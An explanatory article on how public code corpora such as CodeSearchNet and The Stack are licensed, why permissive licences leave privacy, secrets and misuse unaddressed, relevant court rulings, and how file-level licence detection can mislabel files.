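# Licensing and provenance of public code datasets, and what permissive licences leave open on privacy and misuse

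## Public code datasets and why their licences matter

A code corpus is a large dataset of source files that researchers or companies collect from many software projects to study how people program or to train models that write code. The best-known corpora draw mainly on GitHub, a site where developers store and share their work. Their builders usually choose files by licence, the text in which a copyright holder sets out what other people may do with the code. They do this for legal reasons, since anyone who publishes a corpus is redistributing other people's work. Some researchers also cite the licence, or the mere fact that the code was public, as a reason why releasing their data puts nobody at risk.

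### What a corpus copies

A repository is a project's folder of files and the history of changes to them. Developers record their changes in commits. Each commit saves the state of the whole folder at one moment and has an identifier, a string of letters and digits, that anyone can use to retrieve that exact state. A repository can hold several parallel lines of work, called branches, and visitors see the default branch first. A snapshot is the set of files at a single commit, without the history.

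Large corpora consist mostly of snapshots. For The Stack v3, the newest of them, Lozhkov, Larcher and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Hugging Face downloaded the default branch of each repository at its latest commit and stored the commit's identifier alongside the files. If a developer deletes a file the next day, it disappears from the current version of the project but remains in the corpus. Snapshots also overlap heavily because developers often copy from one another. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) counted 51.76 billion files in the 137 million repositories they downloaded for the first version of the dataset, but only 5.28 billion were distinct. Copies of one file can sit in repositories with different licences, so it can be unclear which licence applies to the file.

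Anyone can see a public repository on GitHub, but what they may do with the code depends on copyright and the licence. In nearly every country, copyright gives whoever writes original code the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it as soon as it is written, without registration or notice. A licence is the author's permission to do these things, given in advance to everyone who meets its conditions. On its help page *Open source licensing*, GitHub tells users that they are "under no obligation to choose a license", and it uses the term "open source" only for software that others are free to use, change and distribute. Much public code is therefore not open source. Kocetkov and colleagues found no licence in about 82% of their 137 million repositories. Automatic detection can miss a licence, so the true share is probably somewhat lower, but the detector would have to be very poor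 to change the conclusion that much public code is unlicensed.

### Permissive, copyleft and absent licences

A permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache-2.0, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial and closed-source products, if they keep its notices. Most of these licences require every copy to include the copyright line and licence text. Kocetkov and colleagues detected MIT in 9.6% of repositories, more than any other licence, followed by Apache-2.0 at 2.7%.

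A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also allows copying, changing and redistribution, but it requires anyone who distributes a derived work to do so on the same terms. Weak copyleft licences such as the LGPL and MPL limit that duty to the licensed component, so a larger program that uses the component can have different terms. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) calls copyleft licences "non-permissive", as is common. The label is easy to misread, since these licences do permit redistribution.

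When someone publishes code without a licence, they keep all rights by default. Other people can read the code, but to republish it they need the author's consent or an exception in copyright law, such as fair use in the United States.

The legal status of training a model on code is more contested than that of republishing the code. Kocetkov and colleagues describe two views. One is that a trained model is a derivative work of its training data, so the model and its outputs must comply with every licence in that data. The other is that exceptions such as fair use probably cover the training. Restricting a corpus to permissive licences gives its builder permission to distribute the files, but it does not settle this dispute, because even permissive licences ask for attribution.

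### CodeSearchNet and its redistribution test

Researchers at GitHub and Microsoft released CodeSearchNet in 2019 primarily for work on code search, rather than for training models to write code. A programmer who types "read JSON data" may want a function named `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`, but keyword search works poorly when a query and its answer have so few words in common. In *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge*, GitHub explained that the field had no standard dataset for comparing search methods, and said that it also expected other uses.

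Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) built the corpus in *CodeSearchNet Challenge* from public GitHub repositories that were not forks (copies of another repository under a new owner) and that at least one other project used. They ranked these by stars and forks, GitHub's rough measures of popularity, then removed every project that had no licence or whose licence did not explicitly permit redistribution of parts of the project. They extracted 6,452,446 functions in six programming languages from the remaining projects, of which 2,326,976 had documentation. They used the pairs of functions and documentation as training data. For evaluation, they added 99 search queries and about 4,000 expert judgements of how well particular functions answered them.

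CodeSearchNet was soon put to other uses. Kocetkov and colleagues list CodeBERT and CodeT5, two widely used code models, among those trained on it. Researchers still use the corpus. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), a study of insecure training data, draws on its 455,243 Python entries.

Later writers disagree about what CodeSearchNet's licence filter did. Husain and colleagues tested whether a licence explicitly permitted redistribution, and a GPL project can pass that test. Yet Kocetkov and colleagues describe the corpus's sources as "public and permissive repositories", whereas Al-Kaswan and Izadi state that it contains copyleft code, without giving a count. *Taught by the Flawed* describes the filter as excluding licences that prohibit redistribution, which is a looser rule than the original because a licence that doesn't mention redistribution would pass. Diera, Dahou and colleagues (2023)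 keep close to the original wording in *GenCodeSearchNet*, a benchmark that reuses the corpus. They applied a similar test to a new collection, and the licences that passed included the GPL and LGPL as well as MIT and Apache. This shows that such a test can let GPL code through, though it doesn't prove that CodeSearchNet contains any.

The copy of CodeSearchNet that most people download doesn't give a licence for each entry. According to its Hugging Face documentation page, *Dataset Card for CodeSearchNet corpus*, each entry has a repository name, a file path and a link to the exact commit, while the licence tag for the whole dataset is simply "other". Users have to find out which licence applies to each entry, and anyone who wanted to call CodeSearchNet permissively licensed would first have to go through its list of licences repository by repository and count. Dataset builders can spare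 users this work. *CLARC* (2026), a code-search benchmark for C and C++, draws on sources with mostly permissive licences and a small number of restrictive ones such as the GPL. It tags every sample with its licence and publishes the two groups as separate splits.

### The Stack and its changing rule

The Stack was created as a training set. Its first two versions came from BigCode, a research collaboration that the software company ServiceNow and Hugging Face have led since September 2022. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the series the most influential resource for pre-training code models. BigCode trained its StarCoder models on it, and Nvidia and JetBrains have also used earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch.

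Kocetkov and colleagues restricted version 1 of The Stack to permissively licensed code. They excluded copyleft code because advocates of copyleft licences had objected strongly to its use in machine learning, and they presented the permissive rule as a first step towards giving developers a say over their code. The first release covered 30 languages and 18 licences, but three of those licences (MPL, EPL and LGPL) turned out to be weak copyleft. Version 1.1 dropped those three, expanded the list to 193 licences and raised the number of languages to 358, according to the changelog in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. Repositories with no detected licence remained excluded. Hugging Face notes in a later changelog that release 1.3 removed repositories whose owners had asked for removal before 29 July 2026.

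Version 2 widened the rule to include files without a licence as well as permissively licensed ones. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built it from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They excluded code under commercial licences, reasoning that the creators did not intend commercial use, and code under copyleft licences, because they were unsure how that community viewed model training and there was little such code. Version 3, which Hugging Face released in July 2026 from its own crawl of GitHub, follows the same rule. An automatic detector labels every file either "permissive" or "no_license", according to Hugging Face's documentation of the full corpus, *The Stack v3*.

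| Corpus | Code up to | Size | Languages | Licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | 2019 (year of release) | 6.45 million functions | 6 | Licence must explicitly permit redistribution |
| The Stack v1 | mid-2022 | 6.4 TB | 358 | Permissive only (after the correction in v1.1) |
| The Stack v2 | September 2023 | 67.5 TB | 619 | Permissive, or no licence detected |
| The Stack v3 | 7 August 2025 | 113.7 TB | 770 | Permissive, or no licence detected |

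The sizes for The Stack refer to the full corpora. The version 3 training set, from which Hugging Face removed near-duplicates and low-quality files, is 15.9 TB and covers 713 languages. Language counts differ slightly between documents. For example, Lozhkov and colleagues count 384 languages in version 1.

The rule in the last two rows oddly excludes code whose authors allowed redistribution on conditions, but includes code whose authors gave no permission at all. This had limited practical effect in version 2, because BigCode published file identifiers and left users to fetch the contents from Software Heritage. Version 3 includes the contents, which makes it the first version of The Stack to directly distribute the text of files for which nobody has found a licence. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that such files carry no public right of reuse. Hugging Face has put the collection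 as a whole under an open data licence that requires only attribution, but it reminds users that the original licences still bind them. "The Stack is permissively licensed" was a fair description of version 1 from release 1.1 onwards, but it is wrong for the current version.

### From licence to safety

Licences govern what people may do with a work, but publishing a code corpus also raises other kinds of concern. Source files can contain personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a developer's name or email address. They can also contain secrets, which are credentials such as passwords, API keys and private keys. Someone may also misuse the corpus, or a model trained on it, for example to produce malware or collect email addresses for spam.

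Releasing code can raise privacy or misuse concerns even if the code is permissively licensed. Few authors explicitly argue otherwise, but the assumption tends to appear in the ethics statements and checklists of machine-learning papers. The NeurIPS conference, in its checklist, asks authors what safeguards they have put in place for data or models with a high risk of misuse, and gives scraped datasets as an example. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which introduces a model that writes hardware designs in the language Verilog, answers that the question does not apply because the training data is open-source code from GitHub and the output of an open language model, "with no risk of sensitive content leakage". The conference asks about licences in the next item, so it evidently regards licensing and misuse as separate questions.

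Other papers come close to the same reasoning. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for code-generating models, says there is "no risk of malicious misuse" because it uses public software. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026) also marks the safeguards question as not applicable and cites its reliance on public open-source repositories, though it adds that it runs model-written patches in isolated containers, which is a real precaution against a different danger. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) states that its data comes from public repositories and open registries, and immediately adds that "no private or personal data was collected". It removes the original repository text before release and publishes only metadata and annotations, so it raises fewer concerns than a corpus of whole files would. Diera and colleagues are a borderline case. They see no new risks in their benchmark because its purpose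 is to measure models, and they spend the rest of their ethics section on redistribution rights, but they don't claim that either point follows from the other.

Most of these authors argue from code being "public" or "open source", not from permissive licences as such, and they rely on two different ideas. One is that the material is already visible, so a new copy exposes nothing. The other is that the people who wrote the code agreed to its reuse. The permissive-licence argument combines the two and has some merit, because someone who adds an MIT licence to a project has at least thought about strangers using it, which we can't infer from a repository that is merely public. Still, the people who have worked most closely with these datasets do not reason this way. Al-Kaswan and Izadi discuss security, privacy and licensing under separate headings, and Kocetkov and colleagues, who limited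 their dataset to permissive licences, still list personal information and malicious code as separate concerns.

The premise of this inference is false for The Stack v3 and may be false for CodeSearchNet. Where the premise is true, the conclusion follows only if permissive licences themselves deal with personal data and harmful use, or if permissively licensed files seldom contain anything dangerous. Anyone can check the first condition by reading the licences, which are short, but the second is an empirical claim about hundreds of millions of repositories.

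## What a permissive licence permits, requires and leaves out

### MIT, BSD and Apache, clause by clause

The MIT licence has fewer than 200 words. It opens by allowing "any person obtaining a copy" to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, free of charge and "without restriction". A corpus builder can therefore take ten million MIT-licensed files without asking any author for permission. The grant applies to the software, not to the people mentioned in it.

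In return, the MIT licence requires the copier to include the copyright line and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". It doesn't define a substantial portion. A three-line function from a large project may not count as one, but a whole source file probably does, and corpora like The Stack consist of whole files. For each file in The Stack v3, Hugging Face gives the repository path, the commit identifier and the names of the detected licences. A user can trace the original notice from these while the repository exists. Read literally, though, the MIT condition requires the notice itself, and notices often go missing when files are copied between projects.

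In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court held that people who ignore the attribution terms of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement, not only for breach of contract. Someone who removes the attribution notices therefore risks being treated as if they had no licence to copy the code.

The MIT text ends with a disclaimer. The author supplies the software "as is", accepts no liability and gives no warranty, including any warranty of non-infringement. An MIT notice therefore doesn't promise that the code was the author's to license or that it is safe to run. The disclaimer protects the author against claims from people who use the software. A person whose address appears in a comment loses no rights by it, because they never accepted the terms.

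BSD-3-Clause allows "redistribution and use in source and binary forms", with or without changes, and has a similar disclaimer. Its first two clauses require the notices to stay in the source code and to appear in the documentation or other materials that accompany a compiled program. The third forbids using the names of the copyright holder or contributors to promote derived products without written permission. This clause comes closest to protecting a person, but it only prevents false endorsement.

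Apache-2.0's copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer who deletes a repository or changes its licence can't withdraw permission for copies already in circulation. MIT and BSD don't include the word "irrevocable", but people generally rely on them as if they did. A dataset builder who has kept to the terms therefore has no copyright obligation to remove an Apache-licensed file when its author asks.

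Apache-2.0 also covers patents. Code can implement a patented method, and a bare copyright licence might leave the contributor free to sue users over the patent. Each Apache-2.0 contributor therefore licenses any of their patents that their contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the project. Anyone who sues, claiming that the project infringes a patent, loses this patent licence. MIT and BSD don't mention patents, although some lawyers think their permission to use the software implies a patent licence. The Apache grant doesn't cover patents that belong to outsiders, since contributors can license only what they control.

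The Apache licence also requires anyone who redistributes a modified file to add a prominent notice that they changed it. A corpus builder who replaces an email address with a placeholder to protect privacy should therefore mark the change in Apache-licensed files. It is debatable whether the placeholder itself is a prominent enough notice. All three licences allow this kind of redaction, but none requires it.

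### Whose rights a licence can grant

A licence can grant only the rights that the licensor holds. The person who uploads code to GitHub may not hold the copyright, since employers usually own what their staff write at work. A project with forty contributors can have forty copyright holders, so Apache-2.0 and GitHub's terms of service both place contributions under the project's licence unless the contributor has agreed otherwise. If an employee publishes company code under MIT without authority, the licence notice grants no rights. People who relied on it may still be infringing, and the licence's disclaimer leaves them little recourse against the employee.

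Privacy interests belong to the person whom the information is about. Copyright protects original expression, not facts, so nobody can own or license a copyright in a colleague's telephone number. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which authors often use for text and datasets, states that it doesn't license privacy or publicity rights. The licensor agrees only not to assert their own such rights, and only as far as the licensed use requires. MIT, BSD and Apache-2.0 contain no such clause, but adding one wouldn't let an author consent on a colleague's behalf.

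A permissive licence carries some weight when the personal details in code are the author's own, because authors can make choices about those details. A developer who writes "Copyright 2021" and their name has asked everyone who copies the code to repeat that name. Removing every name and email address from MIT-licensed files would therefore also remove part of the notices that the licence requires dataset builders to keep. Careful redaction has to distinguish copyright lines from stray contact details, which often look alike. The name is personal data in both places, and data protection law may give the author rights over it whatever the licence says.

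### Why open-source licences do not forbid harmful uses

None of the three licences forbids harmful uses, and this is deliberate. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that approves open-source licences, judges them by ten criteria known as the Open Source Definition. The fifth criterion rules out discrimination against any person or group, so an approved licence cannot exclude arms manufacturers. The sixth rules out restrictions on using the program in a particular "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research, so an approved licence cannot prohibit surveillance or malware. It may state that laws such as export controls apply to users, but it may not make compliance with those laws a condition of the licence.

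Some developers have written licences with moral conditions. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, released software under the MIT text plus one sentence requiring that it be used "for Good, not Evil". The Open Source Initiative never approved this licence, the Free Software Foundation classes it as non-free, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation stopped allowing code under it into its projects. Some newer licences for AI models also list forbidden uses, so they too fall outside the Open Source Definition.

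There are good practical arguments for the rule that approved licences can't restrict what code is used for. A modern program may combine hundreds of components, and if each author could add a list of forbidden purposes, users would have to reconcile hundreds of lists before running it. People who write malware would ignore the lists anyway. But a dataset builder who keeps only files under approved permissive licences ends up with code whose licences set no limits on its use, so the filter can't reduce misuse through licence terms.

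A permissive licence doesn't make harmful use lawful. Someone who breaks into a computer with MIT-licensed code commits the same offence as someone who does it with stolen code. The licence only prevents the code's author from objecting on copyright grounds.

### The licence on a collection and the licences on its files

A dataset can be subject to rights separate from those in its contents. In the European Union, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. The United States has no equivalent right, but copyright there can protect an original selection or arrangement of the contents. The Stack v3 uses the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which licenses these rights to users.

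ODC-By doesn't cover the individual items in a database. According to its text, these items may be subject to other rights, including copyright, patent, data protection, privacy and personality rights, which the licence expressly excludes. The Stack v3's open licence therefore doesn't show that the dataset is harmless.

Suppose a user extracts three files from the collection: one under MIT, one under Apache-2.0 and one with no detected licence. ODC-By applies to the collection, but the user must still keep the MIT notice on the first file and comply with Apache-2.0 when redistributing the second. The user has no copyright permission for the third file, because Hugging Face can't license rights it doesn't hold.

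The same division applies to other corpora. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch team's training corpus with roughly 232 billion tokens (word fragments) of code. The team accepted only code under Apache-2.0, MIT, BSD and the Unlicense, which waives nearly all conditions. It redistributes the whole corpus under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. That licence can cover the team's own contributions, but a user who relied on it alone could easily miss the notice conditions that come with the code.

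GitHub's terms of service give other users some rights to unlicensed code. When a developer makes a repository public, other users may view and fork it, and may use and display the code through GitHub's service. But they may reproduce it "solely on GitHub", so the terms don't cover publishing the code in a dataset on another site. GitHub receives somewhat wider rights to store, analyse and archive the content.

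GitHub's acceptable-use policies also let researchers collect public, non-personal information from the site if they publish the results in open-access form. This is GitHub's consent to collection, and it doesn't replace the author's consent to republication. The policies exclude personal information from this permission even when it is public, so GitHub recognises that public information can still raise privacy concerns.

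### Whether training needs a licence at all

Licences matter for training only if training requires permission. In the United States it might not, mainly because of fair use, a doctrine under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Fair use is somewhat easier to establish for code than for novels because so much of code is functional. The Supreme Court relied partly on that point in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), when it found that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java interface code. However, that case concerned reimplementing an interface rather than training a model.

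The rulings on AI training are divided, and none of the main ones concerns code. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted fair use as a defence for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both decisions depended on the evidence in each case, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The judge in *Bartz* also considered the training separately from the permanent library of pirated books Anthropic had kept, and refused to excuse the library. A public code corpus differs from that library in important ways, since its builders copied files that developers had put online themselves, but it is also a stored collection, and its builders republish it. A ruling that training is fair use wouldn't automatically extend to publishing the training data.

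On 29 September 2026, by contrast, the Third Circuit rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a legal-research company, in the first US appeals ruling on AI training, as Brittain (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*. Ross had trained a search engine on 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from its competitor Westlaw, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The court emphasised that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross has since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

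Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea. The doctrine matters for code because there are often few sensible ways to write a routine function. If courts read it more narrowly, copyright protects more everyday code, and companies that train models on that code have a greater need for a licence or a strong fair-use argument.

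European copyright law has explicit exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightholder has reserved the right in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online content. This exception expressly covers computer programs. Article 3 benefits research organisations and doesn't let rightholders opt out, but its list of rights omits those in the software directive. A university that wants to mine code may therefore have a stronger legal basis under Article 4 than under Article 3.

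Opting out is harder in practice than in theory. Van Oort and colleagues point out that a valid reservation needn't be in robots.txt, the file in which a website gives instructions to automated visitors, and that no available crawler reliably recognises every other form. Opting out is even harder for code on GitHub, because individual developers don't control the site's robots.txt. They can put a reservation in a README or a licence file, but a dataset builder would have to look for it there.

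The exceptions also cover only copying and extraction, not making the copies available to the public. Hamburg courts applied the mining exceptions in favour of LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded a photographer's picture while building a dataset. But LAION's published dataset contained links and descriptions, without the images, so the decisions give little support to a builder who publishes whole source files. In a case against OpenAI, a Munich court found in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised by a model, meaning that the model could reproduce them, were copies that the mining exception didn't excuse. That decision gives even less support to a developer whose model reproduces source files.

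Van Oort and colleagues treat it as unresolved whether a model is a derivative work of its training data, and choose their licences as though it were. This is prudent, but if a model is a derivative work, the notice conditions of MIT, BSD and Apache-2.0 may apply to it too, and there is no settled way to attach millions of copyright lines to a model or to the code it generates.

The next major US ruling may come in a group of cases against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, calls them the most important opportunity so far to settle the fair use question. CCIA argues for fair use.

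### Doe v. GitHub

The most prominent case about training on public code did not address the fair-use question. Anonymous programmers sued OpenAI, GitHub and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, over Copilot and Codex, two AI tools that write code. The programmers had published code on GitHub under various licences, and they alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced it almost word for word without the accompanying names, copyright notices and licence terms.

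Their main claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. It also prohibits distributing copies while knowing that this information has been removed or altered. In either case, the person must also know, or have reason to know, that the act will help or hide an infringement. Statutory damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so even rare copying by a widely used tool could have become very expensive.

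The district court dismissed the claim, and the programmers appealed. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question on appeal was whether section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) based the result on the words "remove or alter". By the programmers' own account, the tools create new works that never contained the information, so there was nothing to remove. The panel did find that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial enough risk of injury.

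The court thus rejected what lawyers called the "output" theory but, as Lee notes in *Doe v. Github* (2026), close similarity between an output and an existing file can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information. Lee's employer, CCIA, filed a brief on the winning side, so this concession is more persuasive than the rest of Lee's praise for the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also filed a brief, welcomed the ruling for rejecting an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability (Mullin, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, 2026).

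The programmers also had an "input" theory, about the material that went into the models. The panel declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it by not giving sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. This theory matters more to dataset builders than the output theory, because a file in a corpus is a copy of an existing work, while a model's output may be a new one. If a builder deletes the copyright header from a file and republishes the rest, the reasoning that defeated the output theory wouldn't help the builder, because the file once contained the copyright information. A plaintiff would still have to prove the required knowledge, which may be hard if the builder was merely tidying the data.

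Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal and were still in the complaint when the Ninth Circuit ruled. No later decision on them appears to have been reported. They could matter more for permissive licences than the more widely reported claim under section 1202(b). Miller describes attribution as one of the most common conditions of open-source licences, and a plaintiff suing for breach of contract can argue that a company broke that condition without having to show that it removed anything. None of these claims concerns the privacy of people named in the code.

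### A file with a phone number, a key and an exploit

Suppose a developer called Ana writes a short script that tests office routers for a known flaw and publishes it under the MIT licence. A comment reads "if this breaks, call Tom", followed by Tom's mobile number. The script also contains a live API key for a cloud service, which Ana forgot to remove. The main function is a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to take control of a router. Ana wrote everything herself and had the right to publish it under MIT.

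Tom's number is a fact, so copyright doesn't protect it and Ana's licence doesn't cover it. Tom isn't a party to the licence and may not know that the file exists. Because the MIT licence allows modification, a dataset builder may delete the number, but the licence doesn't require it, and the builder can't answer an objection from Tom by citing the licence.

The API key is unlikely to be protected by copyright either, as a random string of characters contains no original expression. The key gives access to Ana's account, and the cloud provider's contract and the laws against unauthorised access govern who may use that account. Permission to "use" the software doesn't extend to every system for which the software contains a password. Ana also never decided to share the key, so her consent to the reuse of her code doesn't cover it. She should cancel the key, but she can do so only once she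 realises that it is exposed.

For the exploit, by contrast, the licence works as intended, because Ana wrote the code and wants others to use it. Security staff can run it against their own routers and include it in commercial testing products. Attacking somebody's router remains a crime, but a criminal can copy and improve the exploit without infringing Ana's copyright, so complying with the licence does not reduce the risk of misuse.

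If the detector recognised the MIT notice, the script could enter the full version of The Stack v3 with all three items intact. Hugging Face warns that the files in that version are raw and may contain emails, credentials and API keys, and that users are responsible for any redaction. For people who just want to train a model, it recommends the separate training set, from which it has redacted personal data. Such redaction might catch the number and the key, but it isn't meant to catch the exploit, which contains nothing personal or secret.

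### Where the inference fails

The argument that a permissively licensed corpus is safe to release needs more premises than its supporters usually state:

1. Every file in the corpus is under a permissive licence.
2. Whoever applied the licence had the right to do so.
3. By applying it, that person agreed to let anyone copy and republish the file for any purpose.
4. That person's agreement is enough to answer for everyone whom republication could harm.

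The argument's best support is its third premise, which is largely true. Someone who chose the MIT licence can't reasonably complain that a stranger copied the file, or that the copy ended up somewhere unexpected, because the licence doesn't restrict where copies go. Many developers would be pleased by such reuse. This consent comes close to settling the matter for the author's own name in a copyright line.

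The argument fails at the fourth premise. Neither Tom nor the owners of the routers agreed to anything. Ana agreed to share a program, but she didn't know she was also sharing access to her account. The other premises have weaknesses too, since licence labels can be wrong and uploaders sometimes publish code that isn't theirs. But even if every label in a corpus were corrected, an author's permission would not count as permission from other people.

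A supporter could argue, without relying on consent, that the files were already public. This has some force for a file that is still on GitHub, because attackers can search GitHub directly. It is weaker for a file that the author has since deleted or corrected. Bulk access also makes searching easier. Hugging Face's documentation includes a short query that joins the text of Python files across the corpus to their repositories, which would be as convenient for someone looking for passwords as it is for researchers. How much this adds to the risk depends on how many live secrets and personal details the files contain and how many of them have since disappeared from GitHub. A file's licence doesn't show either number.

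## How a licence is assigned to each file

Nobody can check the licences of billions of files by hand, so building a permissively licensed corpus requires software. Many source files don't mention a licence, because developers usually put one licence text in a project's top-level directory and expect it to apply to the whole project. The software therefore has to infer the licence of such files from other files nearby.

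### The four steps in The Stack v3

For The Stack v3, Hugging Face first selects files whose names suggest licence text, such as `LICENSE`, `COPYING`, `MIT.txt` and `NOTICE`, along with `README` files, since many developers state their licence there. Lozhkov and colleagues published the exact name pattern for version 2, and version 3 follows the same method. The pattern looks for about twenty terms that stand alone in a file name, so `LICENCE-MIT` and `about.html` both match. `package.json` doesn't match. Some JavaScript developers name their licence only in that file, so their projects will appear to have no licence.

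Hugging Face then runs ScanCode, an open-source tool, on the selected files. It compares text with a library of known licences and returns a standard identifier for each match, such as `MIT` or `GPL-3.0-only`. Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues (2023), in *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)*, counted 1,879 licence texts in ScanCode's library. They also note that ScanCode looks for any hint of a licence, whether the full text, a short notice or just a mention of its name.

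In the third step, Hugging Face assigns the identifiers to every file in the licence file's directory and the directories below it. A licence file at the top of the repository therefore applies to the whole repository, and one in `src/lib/` applies only to that folder and its subfolders. A file covered by both receives both sets of identifiers, so a licence in a subfolder never overrides the one at the top. If a GPL project contains an MIT-licensed library in a folder with its own licence file, the library's files count as both GPL and MIT.

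Finally, each file gets one of three labels:

- `permissive`: ScanCode found at least one permissive licence and no conflicting non-permissive one.
- `no_license`: ScanCode found nothing, or only legal texts that aren't licences, such as contributor agreements.
- `non_permissive`: all other cases.

Hugging Face releases files with the first two labels and leaves the third group out of both the full corpus and the training set.

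Lozhkov and colleagues compiled the list of permissive licences for version 2 of The Stack by combining a list from the Blue Oak Council, a group of open-source lawyers, with every licence that ScanCode classes as permissive or public domain. The result has hundreds of entries, including Crockford's JSON licence, which requires users to do good and not evil. So "permissive" in The Stack is a slightly wider category than "open source", and a few of the licences in it restrict use.

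### A worked example

Suppose Ana's router script grows into a small project. She keeps the MIT licence in the project's top-level folder and copies a checksum routine from a GPL project into a folder called `vendor`. The routine has a GPL notice in its opening comment, but Ana doesn't copy the other project's licence file. She also writes a README in the documentation folder, where she recommends a different scanner, "available under the GPL".

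```
router-test/
├── LICENSE            MIT licence text
├── main.py            written by Ana
├── vendor/
│   └── crc.c          copied, GPL notice in its first comment
└── docs/
    ├── README.md      mentions a GPL tool
    └── example.py     written by Ana
```

ScanCode reads only `LICENSE` and `README.md`, because no other file matches the name pattern. It finds the MIT licence in `LICENSE` and probably reports the GPL for `README.md`. The MIT result applies to the whole project, and the GPL result only to `docs/`.

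| File | Licences passed to it | Label | Actual licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main.py` | MIT | `permissive` | MIT |
| `vendor/crc.c` | MIT | `permissive` | GPL |
| `docs/example.py` | MIT, GPL | `non_permissive` | MIT |

The second row is a false acceptance. ScanCode never opens `crc.c`, so it misses the GPL notice in the first comment, and Hugging Face publishes the file with a label that contradicts that notice. The third row is a false exclusion, because Ana's example is under MIT and only the README beside it mentions somebody else's licence. This assumes that any non-permissive identifier counts as a conflict, which is the plainest reading of the rule.

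Small changes to the project give quite different results. If Ana moves the README to the top folder, where most projects keep theirs, the GPL result applies to every file and the method excludes the whole project, including `crc.c`, though for the wrong reason. If she copies the GPL licence file into `vendor/` along with the routine, the method correctly excludes `crc.c` and keeps `main.py`. If she deletes her own `LICENSE` file, `main.py` and `crc.c` both become `no_license`, and Hugging Face still releases them.

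Excluding a permissively licensed file by mistake only loses some usable data, whereas labelling a GPL file as permissive misleads users into thinking they may put its code into a closed-source product, which its author never allowed.

### How versions 1 and 2 differed

For version 1 of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues classified whole repositories by licence. GitHub records a licence when the owner selects one through the website, and GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity, listed one for 26.4 million of their repositories. They ran go-license-detector on the other 110.9 million. For each licence-like file, it returns a list of possible licences with confidence scores. A repository counted as permissive only if the highest-scoring licence for every such file was permissive, so a single README might have disqualified an entire project.

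They applied a more lenient rule to files, keeping any file that appeared in at least one permissively licensed repository. This kept permissively licensed files that were also copied into GPL projects but, as they acknowledged, it also let in restricted files wrongly copied into permissive projects.

Across the 30 languages of the first release, keeping only permissive code reduced the data from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB and the number of files from 1.63 billion to 317 million. By volume, about half of the Rust code remained, but only about 1% of the SQL. Kocetkov and colleagues then trained small models on the Python files. Those trained on permissive code matched earlier published results for the code models Codex and CodeGen, but those trained on code under all licences beat them by a large margin, which gives anyone who wants the best possible model a reason to include code under other licences.

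For version 2, Lozhkov and colleagues began to assign licences file by file, using ScanCode and the directory rule, and added files for which they found no licence. Where GHArchive had a licence for the repository, they used that instead of running ScanCode. If GHArchive had recorded MIT for Ana's project, `example.py` would presumably have been accepted along with `crc.c`. When they set out the new rule, they give no reason for adding code without a licence. The deduplicated data for 32 popular languages grew from 0.9 TB to 6.5 TB between the two versions, though newer code and a different source also contributed.

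### How often the labels are wrong

Hugging Face warns that "license attribution is only as accurate as ScanCode and the GitHub metadata" and asks users to report mistakes. If anything, this understates the problem, because even a flawless ScanCode would mislabel `crc.c`. The error comes from the choice of files to scan.

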